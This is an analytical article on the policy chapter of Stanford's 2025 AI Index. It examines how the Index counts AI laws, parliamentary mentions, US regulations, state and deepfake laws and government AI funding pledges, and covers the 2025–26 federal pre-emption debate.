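# The policy chapter of Stanford's 2025 AI Index: AI laws, regulations, public money and safety institutes

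## What the chapter reports and how it counts

The AI Index is a yearly statistical report on artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It covers research, technical performance, the economy, education, public opinion and government policy. Chapter 6 of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, "Policy and Governance", reports what governments did about AI in 2024. The Index's researchers gathered most of the numbers themselves, largely by searching the websites of parliaments and official gazettes.

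The chapter opens with six findings. US states passed 131 AI-related laws in 2024, up from 49 in 2023, while Congress passed few. Governments from Canada to Saudi Arabia announced large sums for AI infrastructure. Mentions of AI in the proceedings of 75 legislatures rose by 21.3%. More countries founded or promised AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models. US federal agencies issued 59 AI-related regulations, up from 25 in 2023. More states passed laws against deepfakes, which are recordings or images made or altered with AI to show people saying or doing things they didn't.

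These figures cover several kinds of legal document. A bill is a proposal before a legislature. It becomes a law once the legislature passes it and, in most systems, a head of state or governor signs it. A regulation is a detailed rule that an executive body, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, writes under powers given to it by a law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. Congress does not vote on it, and a later president can revoke it with another order. Stanford HAI uses these terms loosely. It writes "bills passed into law" in chart titles and "laws" in the text, and it includes executive orders and agency guidance in its count of regulations.

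### The keyword search

The researchers counted laws, mentions and regulations by searching for the phrase "artificial intelligence". For laws, they searched the full text of legislation in each country's own language. They counted a law if it contained the phrase at least once, had been passed by a national legislature and signed, and had not later been repealed. If an amendment added AI to an older law, they used the year of the amendment.

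The count of laws excludes rules from governments, regulators and international bodies. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024, is the most obvious omission. It appears in the chapter's timeline of policy news but not in the total, because no national legislature enacted it. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counted EU regulations separately, with 32 for 2023 and a peak of 46 in 2021, but the 2025 edition has no such series.

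China is a similar case. Its binding rules on synthetic media and generative AI came from regulators, so the chapter counts only four Chinese laws from 2016 to 2024. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of how ready countries are to manage AI risks, instead checks whether AI-specific legal obligations, including departmental rules, are in force and whether general-purpose, generative or frontier models face mandatory obligations. A country can do well on that test with hardly any statutes that contain the phrase "artificial intelligence".

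The search also misses laws that deal with AI under another name, such as "automated decision system" or "machine learning". For US states, the researchers made up for this by adding laws from a tracker run by the firm MultiState, but they had no similar source for other countries.

### Laws worldwide

By this method Stanford HAI found 204 AI-related laws in 39 of 114 countries between 2016 and 2024. Forty of them date from 2024, up from 30 in 2023, which made 2024 the second-highest year after 2022. Russia came first in 2024 with seven laws, ahead of Belgium and Portugal with five each and the United States with four. (The totals include Hong Kong and Macao, which the Index searched as well.)

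Three of the five sample laws from 2024 deal with AI fairly directly. Latvia required parties to disclose AI-generated content in paid campaign material. Austria set up an advisory centre for AI with €700,000 a year. Russia amended its personal data rules so that government bodies could use anonymised data for AI.

The French example is harder to classify. French Parliament's *LOI no 2021-1382 du 25 octobre 2021* (2021) is a law on access to cultural works. Its first chapter merges two media and copyright authorities into one regulator, ARCOM, and strengthens the fight against online piracy. A second law amended it in May 2024 and, according to the Index, authorised ARCOM to use AI, for instance to detect copyright infringement. The amending law is broad, and its headings in JORF (2024), the French official gazette, range from the protection of minors online to competition in the data economy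 and games with tradable digital objects. It is the only French law in the 2024 count. The Index describes AI as a tool for a media regulator, and nothing in its description suggests that the law restricts AI or sets standards for it. Under the keyword rule, it still counts as an AI-related law, with the same weight as a statute devoted to AI.

The Belgian sample appears not to meet the Index's own rule, which admits only laws that a legislature has passed. It is a royal decree, an act of the executive, that creates a committee to advise the federal government on AI. It is unclear whether Belgium's 18 entries since 2016 include other decrees, but if they do, those decrees contribute to its high rank.

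Large bills, by contrast, lower the count. Every year the US Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which includes many smaller bills that legislators first proposed separately. The act adds one to the total however many AI provisions it has, so Stanford HAI warns that the figures may be too low. This probably distorts comparisons between countries more than it distorts the trend, since a parliament that passes the same provisions as ten separate acts adds ten to its total.

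The totals also differ between editions. Stanford HAI had previously reported 148 laws for 2016 to 2023, in 32 of 128 countries. Subtracting the 40 laws from 2024 from the newer total of 204 leaves 164 for the same years. In a footnote, Stanford HAI attributes the difference to a smaller sample of countries, after some legislative databases became hard to access. But dropping countries can only lower the count, so the extra laws must come from better searching or a broader rule for which laws count. The rule about amended laws, which brought in the French example, does not appear in the methods of the 2024 edition.

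Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) made a larger change in method. It used data from Digital Policy Alert, a database of government decisions on digital policy, and covered only the G20, a group of large economies. It therefore left out Portugal and Belgium, which ranked second and fourth in the 2025 edition's ranking since 2016. The table compares the three editions for the countries that appear in all of them, and for Japan and China.

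| Country | 2024 edition (laws, 2016–23) | 2025 edition (2016–24) | 2026 edition (2016–25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23 | 27 | 25 |
| South Korea | 11 | 13 | 17 |
| Russia | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Italy | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| France | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Germany | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Japan | not shown | 4 | 10 |
| China | not shown | 4 | 1 |

Five of these countries have fewer laws in the 2026 edition than in the 2025 one, although a cumulative count should never fall as years are added. Russia's drop is the steepest, with five laws over ten years, fewer than the seven that the 2025 edition listed for 2024 alone. Stanford HAI now lists Russia among countries with "very few, if any," AI-specific laws. The word "AI-specific" suggests a narrower test than whether a law contains a phrase, but neither edition reconciles the two lists. The United States' lead looks safe because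 it appears in all three columns, but Russia's first place in 2024 does not hold under the new source.

### Mentions in parliament

Parliaments often discuss AI without legislating on it, and the Index tracks those discussions too. For the 2025 edition, the researchers searched the minutes of legislatures in 73 countries, plus Hong Kong and Macao, for the phrase "artificial intelligence". Each session whose minutes contain the phrase counts as one mention, whether a single member used it in passing or the whole chamber debated AI all day. Mentions rose 21.3%, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. Spain had the most in 2024 with 314, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123.

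The previous edition reported 2,175 mentions for 2023, with the United Kingdom first at 405, the United States second at 240 and Australia third at 227. The 2025 edition's total for 2023 is 28% lower. Comparing the old figure for 2023 with the new one for 2024 therefore gives a fall of 13%, whereas the Index reports a rise of 21%. In a footnote, the 2025 edition attributes "minor differences" to a slight adjustment of method and specifies that it counts by session. The sample also shrank from 80 countries to 75 countries and territories, and Israel was among those that dropped out.

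Under the new method, the United Kingdom's count fell by more than half, while Spain's total for 2016 to 2023 did not change. The 2024 edition gave the United Kingdom 1,490 mentions for 2016 to 2023, and the 2025 edition gives it 710, although the period is a year longer. Spain's count rose from 886 to 1,200, and the 314 mentions from 2024 account for the whole increase. Perhaps the Spanish parliament's website had always returned one result per session, in which case the old ranking was unfair to Spain and the new one is better. Or perhaps the researchers did not recount Spain. The published method does not show which explanation is right, and until that is known, Spain's first place is a weak finding.

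*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted mentions of AI differently across countries. It counted events in the Congressional Record, such as the reading of a bill, for the United States, but individual comments or remarks for the United Kingdom and Canada. A debate with thirty speakers could therefore count thirty times in the British Parliament and once in the US Congress. Counting by session in every country removes this mismatch, but it caps each parliament's count at the number of sessions it holds. Once AI comes up at nearly every session, the count stops rising, however much more the members talk about it.

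The session rule allows China at most one mention a year. The National People's Congress meets once a year and publishes no full proceedings, so the researchers searched only the premier's annual Report on the Work of the Government. China's place near the bottom of the ranking therefore reflects what it publishes much more than how often its officials discuss AI.

Stanford HAI also plotted mentions against laws and found that countries that discuss AI more tend to pass more laws on it. It names Belgium, Portugal and Russia as exceptions, with many laws and little recorded discussion. These are three of the four countries with the most laws in that edition, so the relationship looks rather weak among the countries that legislate most.

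The evidence for long-run growth is stronger. The older method showed mentions rising almost tenfold between 2016 and 2023, and the newer one shows them rising more than ninefold between 2016 and 2024. A separate search of US congressional committee reports also found growth, with 136 mentions in the 2023–24 Congress, 83.8% more than in the previous one. The worldwide series ends in 2024. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI replaced it with a count of witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI, which rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, a paper from December 2025, still uses the 2024 edition's superseded figures of 148 laws and 2,175 mentions.

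### Federal regulations

To count regulations, the researchers searched the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, which carries documents from more than 436 agencies. They found 59 AI-related regulations in 2024 and 25 in 2023. The 2024 edition gave the same figure for 2023, so this series, unlike the other two, was not revised between editions.

The number of agencies also doubled, from 21 to 42, which Stanford HAI reads as a sign of growing interest across a wider range of regulators. More parts of the government did mention AI in 2024, but the 42 agencies are not all independent of one another, because the count lists some departments and their subordinate bodies separately. The Department of Health and Human Services comes first with 14 regulations, and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which belong to that department, come next with seven. The Bureau of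 Industry and Security, which writes export controls, is also counted separately from the Commerce Department above it. A regulation can have several issuing agencies, so a single Medicare rule may count toward both the department and its subordinate body. The equivalent chart in the 2024 edition also has separate rows for "Office of Inspector General" and "Office of the Inspector General".

What the documents do varies as much as it does among the laws. Of the five that the chapter describes, three concern national security:

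- an executive order against the transfer of Americans' bulk sensitive data to countries of concern;
- an export-control rule on chip-making equipment and supercomputers;
- a Treasury rule on American investment in sensitive technologies abroad.

The fourth is a circular in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained that employers who use background dossiers or algorithmic scores must comply with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a law much older than these tools. The fifth is an interpretive rule in which the Federal Election Commission explained that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation in campaigns is "technology neutral," so it applies whether or not someone uses AI to misrepresent a candidate or party. The chapter counts this rule as an AI-related regulation, although in it the Commission declined to write a special rule for AI.

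At least one of the five is no longer in effect. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its circular in May 2025, along with many other guidance documents, through a notice in the Federal Register. In January 2025 the Justice Department published a rule to carry out the order on bulk data, and that rule is among the samples in the 2026 edition. The same policy therefore produced an AI-related regulation in two successive years.

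The method misleads most in its count for 2025, because an order that removes rules adds one to the count, just as an order that imposes them does. Stanford HAI found 58 AI-related regulations that year, one fewer than in 2024, and described the pace as steady. But federal policy had reversed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. He then issued an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, which required agencies to suspend or rescind actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy.

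The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the AI-related regulations of 2025, compared with five in 2023. The seven samples for 2025 include orders to promote AI education and the export of American AI, and a December order directed against state AI laws. Three of the seven appeared in the Federal Register before the change of president on January 20. The new administration rescinded one of those three in May, a rule that would have controlled exports of advanced chips and of the trained parameters of some AI models. The rule remains among the samples, whereas the count of laws in the 2025 edition excludes laws that a legislature has repealed.

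### How much of it is about AI

The Index once partly addressed these problems. For the 2024 edition, two people read each law and regulation and graded its relevance to AI as low, medium or high, and a third settled disagreements. High meant the document was fundamentally about AI, like the AI Training Act of 2022, which requires AI training for staff of federal agencies. Medium meant a broader document had substantial AI provisions, like the defence authorisation for 2022. Low meant the document mentioned AI in passing, like an appropriations act for 2019 that encouraged agencies to consider training workers in fields such as cybersecurity, energy and AI.

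The totals include many laws and regulations with little focus on AI. Of the 28 laws that Stanford HAI counted worldwide for 2023, two were highly relevant to AI, 18 were of medium relevance and eight mentioned it in passing. Of the 25 US federal regulations counted for that year, four were highly relevant, seven were of medium relevance and 14, more than half, had no significant focus on AI. The coders who graded relevance also marked whether each document expanded or restricted AI, which would have made the reversal of 2025 immediately visible.

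The 2025 edition has neither kind of grade. An introductory sentence carried over from the year before still mentions an analysis of the regulations' "topics, scope, regulatory intent", but the section gives only the yearly total, the breakdown by agency and the five samples. If the proportions of 2023 had held in 2024, about three of the 40 laws and nine of the 59 regulations would have been mainly about AI. The published totals don't show whether the increase from 25 regulations to 59 came from regulations mainly about AI or from documents that mention it once.

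## State AI laws in the United States

According to Stanford HAI, US states passed one AI-related law in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. California passed 22 of the 131, Utah 12 and Maryland eight, together about a third of the total. That year, members of Congress proposed 221 AI-related bills, up from 171 in 2023, and Congress passed four.

The states' lead of 131 laws to four is somewhat exaggerated, because each of the fifty legislatures can pass its own version of the same law. The rate of passage is a fairer comparison, and it also favours the states. The number of bills Congress passed was less than 2% of the number its members proposed. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 state bills introduced in 2024 and 99 laws enacted, or 16%.

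The state count combines MultiState's list with the Index's usual keyword search, which counted a law only if the phrase appeared in its final version, not just in the bill as introduced. The chapter maps each state's total from 2016 to 2024 but does not give the sum, which is 265. Half of those laws date from 2024. California has 42 of the 265, and seven states, including Alaska, Kansas and Missouri, have none.

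In the previous edition, Stanford HAI counted 38 state laws for 2023, not 49, and the figures on its map for 2016 to 2023 add up to 96. The 2025 edition's total for the same period is 134 (265 minus the 131 laws of 2024). The addition of MultiState's list may explain much of the increase, but the researchers also seem to have removed a few laws, since Maryland has one fewer for those years than before. Comparing the old 38 for 2023 with the new 131 for 2024 gives a rise of 245%, but the 2025 edition's own figures give 167%.

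### Five laws from the count

Stanford HAI describes five of the 131 laws, and two of them plainly regulate AI. Colorado's Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence, usually known as the Colorado AI Act, covers "high-risk" systems, which influence decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and medical care. Developers of these systems and businesses that use them must take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Consumers can correct or appeal decisions, and the systems must undergo regular impact assessments. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to offer free tools for detecting AI-generated content and to put clear, permanent disclosures on what their systems generate. The penalty is $5,000 per violation.

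Alabama's law makes it a crime to distribute deceptive AI-generated media within 90 days of an election in order to mislead voters or harm a candidate. It exempts satire, news reporting and media with a clear disclaimer. The penalties apply to whoever distributes the material, so the law affects political campaigns much more than it affects AI developers.

The other two are hard to call AI laws. Massachusetts allocated $1.26 billion to information technology, cybersecurity and broadband, of which $25 million, or 2%, is for AI and machine learning in state government. New York required social media companies to publish their terms of service and report on them to the attorney general. Stanford HAI's description of the New York law does not mention AI. The law was presumably included because its text contains the phrase or because MultiState had it on its list.

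Two of the five laws have little to do with AI, but that proportion may not hold for all 131, because Stanford HAI chose the five to show a range of concerns rather than at random.

### Why other trackers get different numbers

Other organisations count state legislation with different filters. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit, counted bills that could affect private companies that develop or use AI. They left out bills that mention AI in passing, changes to criminal law, and legislation on elections, housing, agriculture, workforce development and public education. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* covers AI-related measures up to June 27, 2025.

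| Source | Bills introduced in 2025 | Enacted in 2025 | Enacted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | not given | 150 | 131 |
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | 99 |
| Gluck and colleagues | 210 | about 9% of the 210 | not given |
| Brookings | 260 | 22, by June 27 | not given |

Stanford HAI's and MultiState's counts of enacted laws are close for 2025 but far apart for 2024. The Index added MultiState's laws to its own, so at least 32 of its 131 laws for 2024 were not on MultiState's list, assuming that list has not changed since. Because the 2024 counts differ, the number of state laws enacted grew by 15% in 2025 according to Stanford HAI and by 45% according to MultiState.

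In a footnote to the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI describes the state count as including only laws whose final text contains the phrase, and does not mention additions from MultiState. Removing the earlier additions should have lowered the totals for past years. But the new state map adds up to 416 laws, 151 more than the old one, and the 150 laws from 2025 would account for almost all of that increase. Either the researchers had taken very few laws from MultiState, or the earlier additions are still in the total.

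The gap between 1,208 bills and 210 is mostly due to differences in subject matter. Gluck and colleagues leave out criminal law and elections, which excludes most deepfake legislation, and that made up nearly half of MultiState's enacted laws. Their enactment figures are a little hard to reconcile. They write that most of the enacted bills, about 19 in all, concerned government use of AI or state investment, but elsewhere they count 11 signed laws that directly affect the private sector, with nine more awaiting a governor's decision.

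The date of a count matters too, because California's governor signs many bills in the autumn. In a September 18 paper, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) ranked California 12th among the states for AI bills signed into law. California ranked first in Stanford HAI's figures for the full year. Gluck and colleagues found that Republicans had sponsored close to 75% of the enacted bills before California's autumn signings and about 41% after them.

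### The "1,000 bills" claim

In 2025 opponents of state regulation often pointed out that the states were considering more than 1,000 AI bills. That is an accurate count of the bills introduced, but people disagree about how many such bills would restrict anyone who builds AI. A computational study by the ACLU (2026) and Brown University used a larger set of 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decision systems, dating from 2023 to mid-April 2025.

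Very few state AI bills would impose substantive regulations, according to the Consumer Federation of America. It cited Dean Ball, a White House science and technology official, who put the number of substantive regulations at a few dozen, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who noted that some, if not many, of the bills simply create task forces or allocate funding. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) describes the vast majority as harmless, such as bills to set up study committees or to punish people who distribute AI-generated child pornography.

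MultiState's breakdown of the 144 laws of 2025 supports this view:

- 67 restrict deepfakes;
- 28 place specific mandates on private developers or deployers of AI, most of them narrow;
- 27 contain no mandates at all;
- 22 place mandates only on government use of AI.

Measured against the 1,208 bills introduced that year, the 28 laws with mandates on private AI companies come to about 2%.

A few state laws can still change how an industry works across the country. A company that offers the same AI model in every state may find it easier to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere than to build separate versions. Stanford HAI made this point about a 2024 California bill on the safety of advanced models, comparing it with the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt European rules well beyond Europe. Many leading AI developers are also based in California. Adler therefore answers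 the claim that 1,000 bills threaten the industry, but does not show that state laws matter little. Judging their effect would require looking at the few broad laws individually rather than counting bills.

### Deepfake laws

The chapter treats deepfakes separately, using a database from the nonprofit Public Citizen. State deepfake laws mostly cover deceptive material about elections and sexual images of real people made without their consent. The chapter's opening summary and the analysis that follows give different numbers for both categories.

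Five states had laws on election deepfakes before 2024: California, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas and Washington. The chapter's summary gives 15 more states for 2024 and its analysis gives 12, for a total of 20 or 17. The chapter's chart ends at 20 election laws, so perhaps the 15 are laws and the 12 are states. One state can pass several laws, as California did in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed three bills on election content.

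The analysis reports that 30 states have laws on intimate deepfakes, 25 with laws that protect everyone and five with laws that protect only minors. The summary reports that 24 states had passed "regulations targeting deepfakes" but doesn't specify the kind. The figure of 30 is better supported because it comes with a breakdown. The analysis also names Ohio and Wyoming as the only states yet to adopt any regulation of intimate deepfakes, which cannot be right if 20 states have no law. The accompanying map has a category for pending bills, so the sentence probably means that only these two states had neither a law nor a pending bill.

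Some of these laws may not survive in court. A federal judge temporarily blocked one of California's new election laws two weeks after Newsom signed it, because its vague definition of "harmful" depictions threatened constitutionally protected speech. Laws on intimate images have had wider support, and are among the few areas where Congress has also acted. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to distribute intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent, and gave online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a report.

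### State laws in 2025 and 2026

States passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, another record. California passed 20, Texas 12 and New York 10, and by the end of the year only Missouri and Rhode Island had never passed one. As with federal regulations, the total includes both measures that restrict AI and measures that protect its use. Montana's Right to Compute Act limits the government's power to restrict the lawful use of computers and AI tools, but it also requires risk management policies for critical infrastructure controlled by AI.

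Legislators were moving from broad frameworks to narrower duties, often to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. About 11% of the bills that Gluck and colleagues followed covered high-risk or automated decisions, and only five of these advanced beyond one chamber. Texas passed its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act only after dropping most of the obligations on private companies. Utah required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and barred their suppliers from selling users' health data. California required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

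Colorado went furthest with its 2024 act but has struggled to put it into effect. In 2025 its legislators tried to narrow the act, failed to agree on amendments, and postponed the main compliance dates to mid-2026. In July 2026 AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, listed the date as January 1, 2027, which would mean a second postponement, but the site is a weak source. The act is among the 131 state laws counted for 2024, although its main duties did not apply in 2024 or 2025.

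California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced models, often called frontier models, to test them for safety before release, and it would have allowed the state attorney general to sue over AI-related harm. Supporters considered it necessary for accountability, while critics thought it would stifle development, especially of models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, arguing that its standards were excessive, and commissioned a policy report from experts. The report, published in June 2025, warned of "irreversible harms" and recommended transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers.

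Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The main change from SB 1047 is that SB 53 relies on disclosure instead of requiring safety tests. New York followed with the RAISE Act. MultiState describes both as laws that require frontier developers to draft and share safety reports. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois became the third state with such a law in 2026 and went further by requiring independent audits of certain large developers.

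The published figures for 2026 as a whole count bills rather than laws. By March 20, legislators in 44 states and Washington, D.C., had introduced more than 800 AI bills, according to a state legislation tracker cited in Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 bills over the year that dealt specifically with chatbots. About one bill in eight became law in 2025, so these numbers are a poor guide to how many bills will become law in 2026.

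### The dispute over pre-emption

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. A federal law can set a ceiling, which displaces stricter state rules, or a floor, which leaves them in force. Since 2025, supporters of a ceiling have tried several times to get one for AI.

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. The Senate removed it on July 1, 2025, and Congress passed the budget without it. *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, noted that the moratorium would have stopped the more than 1,000 bills then pending in the states.

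In December 2025 Trump turned to an executive order, which could not cancel state laws but put indirect pressure on states. It told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. It also tied some federal funding to states' willingness to avoid conflicting laws, and called for a uniform federal standard that would pre-empt them. Child safety, data centres and state governments' own purchases of AI were exempt. The order does not seem to have deterred the states much. Six months later they were increasingly regulating AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026).

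On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the next proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. This pre-emption was much narrower than the moratorium. It would clearly have threatened laws like SB 53, but most deepfake laws concern how people use AI rather than how companies develop it.

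A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

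In July Obernolte, Trahan and the Republican Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, with transparency rules, audits and incident reporting for the largest developers. Its sponsors still wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a draft that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

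The main arguments for a single national rule are cost and uncertainty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, repeated them on December 1. Jones (2026) writes in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* that companies operating across state lines face varying definitions, obligations and enforcement standards, which raise compliance costs and make new technologies harder to develop. Another argument is that it is undemocratic for California to set policy, in effect, for the other 49 states.

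Defenders of state action can point out that Congress has still not passed a law on high-risk systems or chatbots. Support for state laws also crosses party lines. The Consumer Federation of America counted 219 AI bills signed into law, 136 of them in states that Trump won in 2024. States can also correct their mistakes, as Colorado tried to do, before a rule applies to the whole country.

Neither side's case depends much on the total number of laws. The cost argument is strongest where several states regulate the same companies in different ways, as California, New York and Illinois now do with frontier developers. Even there, the different rules can be compatible, since a company can publish a safety report for California and also undergo an audit for Illinois. Evidence that a company cannot comply with two states' laws at once would support pre-emption far more strongly than a count of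 bills.

By early December 2026, the leading federal proposals had shifted from limiting state AI laws to setting a minimum standard that states could exceed. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) identify three serious bills on frontier AI: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would pre-empt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". None of the three has become law.

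## Government money for AI: pledges and recorded spending

One of the chapter's headline findings lists five government pledges for AI, which come to about $260 billion. These are sums that governments announced, whether or not they had budgeted them. A later part of the chapter estimates how much public bodies in the United States and Europe committed to AI through contracts and grants, which comes to about $6 billion for 2023.

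### The five pledges

| Country | Pledge as printed | Who was to pay | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | $2.4 billion | federal budget | computing power, start-ups, small businesses, affected workers, a safety institute |
| China | $47.5 billion | state investment fund | chip production |
| France | €109 billion | mainly private companies | data centres |
| India | $1.25 billion | government, with private partners | AI chips, a data platform, models, start-ups |
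| Saudi Arabia | $100 billion | sovereign wealth fund and partners | a national AI industry |

Only Canada and India pledged ordinary budget money, and their share is about $3 billion, or little more than 1% of the total.

Canada's $2.4 billion pledge is in Canadian dollars, worth about 1.8 billion US dollars. Stanford HAI gives the currency in its timeline of policy news but not in its headline finding, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025) also omits it. Most of the pledge, CA$2 billion over five years, was for computing power, and in December 2024 the government promised up to CA$240 million to Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. The timeline lists Singapore's figure as "$1B" without specifying Singapore dollars, the currency its finance minister was using.

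India launched its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 and planned to provide more than 10,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. By May 2025 it had arranged access to more than 34,000, mostly by subsidising the use of privately owned chips.

China's money is the third phase of the "Big Fund", which has backed the country's chip industry, including its two largest foundries, since 2014. An investment fund differs from a grant because it buys stakes in companies and may get its money back. The Big Fund supports chip-making in general, and the chapter gives no estimate of how much of its money will go to AI chips. It is only one channel for Chinese state money. According to Quartz, the 2026 edition cites an estimate that government guidance funds (state-backed investment funds) have put $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000.

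Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund leads Project Transcendence, which includes a $5 billion to $10 billion partnership with Alphabet, Google's parent company. The chapter does not separate the fund's own money from its partners'. In May 2025 the fund launched an AI company, Humain.

Stanford HAI counts existing large AI supercomputers that are state-owned or public-private, which gives a rough idea of what governments have built. By 2025 China had 85, Europe and Central Asia 44, and North America 41. South Asia had two, and the Middle East and North Africa had three, despite the large sums pledged in the Gulf. The count doesn't reflect the size of each machine, and it probably excludes most of the chips in the Indian scheme.

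### France's €109 billion

President Macron announced the €109 billion on February 9, 2025, the day before an AI summit in Paris. Managers, a Tunisian business magazine, reported that the money would come from private companies over the following years. Multinationales' *Behind the data center boom in France* (2026) also describes it as private-sector investment. The chapter's statement that France "committed" the money therefore overstates the government's role.

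Some of the investors are state-owned, though. A planned data-centre campus at Fouju, near Paris, brings together Nvidia, the French AI developer Mistral, France's public investment bank Bpifrance and MGX, an investment firm owned by Abu Dhabi. The chapter's timeline also lists MGX separately, with a target of $100 billion in assets. Anyone who adds up the chapter's announcements could count the same money twice, once as Abu Dhabi's investment and once as France's.

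A year after the summit, developers had secured 26 of the 63 suitable sites listed in the Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026). Of the 13 developers that had announced projects at the summit or at the government's investment events, more than three quarters had secured a site or were about to. Developers wanted 28.6 gigawatts of electrical power in total, of which 5.8 gigawatts had both a site and a commitment to connect it to the grid. The ministry did not report how much anyone had spent.

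Data center projects had reserved 5 gigawatts of power at the end of 2024 and nearly 21 by October 2026, according to *Centres de donnée Data centers* (Breizh-Info, 2026), a regional news site's account of a French think tank's research. But a reservation is weak evidence that a project will be built. Loupia (2026) reports in *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu'à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center* that connecting to the grid can take up to nine years in the most crowded parts of the Paris region, longer than permits and construction take. "Phantom" projects may be lengthening the queue for connections. The Fouju campus also faces six legal challenges from environmental groups, according to *L'Institut Paris Région prévient que la puissance des data centers franciliens pourrait* (Le Fil IA, 2026), an AI-written summary of a Le Monde article.

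In June 2026 France announced another €93 billion of investment at its annual Choose France event. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch built on other people's billions* (Stanciuc, 2026) highlights a data-centre plan of up to €75 billion by the Japanese investor SoftBank. According to *Choose France 2026* (Nachez, 2026), only €45 billion of the €93 billion was firm, and the rest consisted of conditional maximums and multi-year plans. Investors and voters can therefore learn rather little from the total about what companies will build.

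### Britain's cancelled £1.3 billion

Public funding pledges can also be cancelled. In 2023 Britain's Conservative government promised £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million for computing power through the AI Research Resource programme. The Labour government that followed cancelled both in August 2024, saying its predecessor had left them "underfunded". In June 2025 it announced up to £750 million for a new supercomputer at Edinburgh.

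A running total of British announcements would therefore count more or less the same project twice, at £800 million and £750 million. The chapter's timeline lists the cancellation, but the headline finding mentions only new pledges.

### How the Index finds AI contracts and grants

Budgets don't reliably show how much governments spend on AI, because governments don't always spend what they budget and often fund AI within larger programmes. The AI Index instead uses records of contracts and grants. Its US data come from USAspending, a federal database. Its European data come mainly from Tenders Electronic Daily, where EU law requires public bodies to publish contracts above certain values, and it adds several national databases for Britain.

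The researchers first machine-translated the European descriptions into English. They then compiled a dictionary of AI terms from a published vocabulary, their own additions and related terms generated with a language model, and marked every contract or grant that matched it. They used other models to estimate how likely each match was to be about AI. People checked the matches that scored below 20% and all high-value tenders, and the rest were included automatically.

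This filter is more careful than the single phrase the Index uses for laws and regulations. But a match shows only that a contract involves AI, and the researchers could not separate the AI part of the price from the rest.

The data also have large gaps. They leave out China, the EU's own institutions, Northern Ireland and all grants outside the United States. Of the matched tenders, 26.8% have no dollar value. In addition, 49 US agencies did not report to USAspending. Together they accounted for over $5 billion of net spending of all kinds in the 2022 fiscal year.

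### Results for 2013 to 2023

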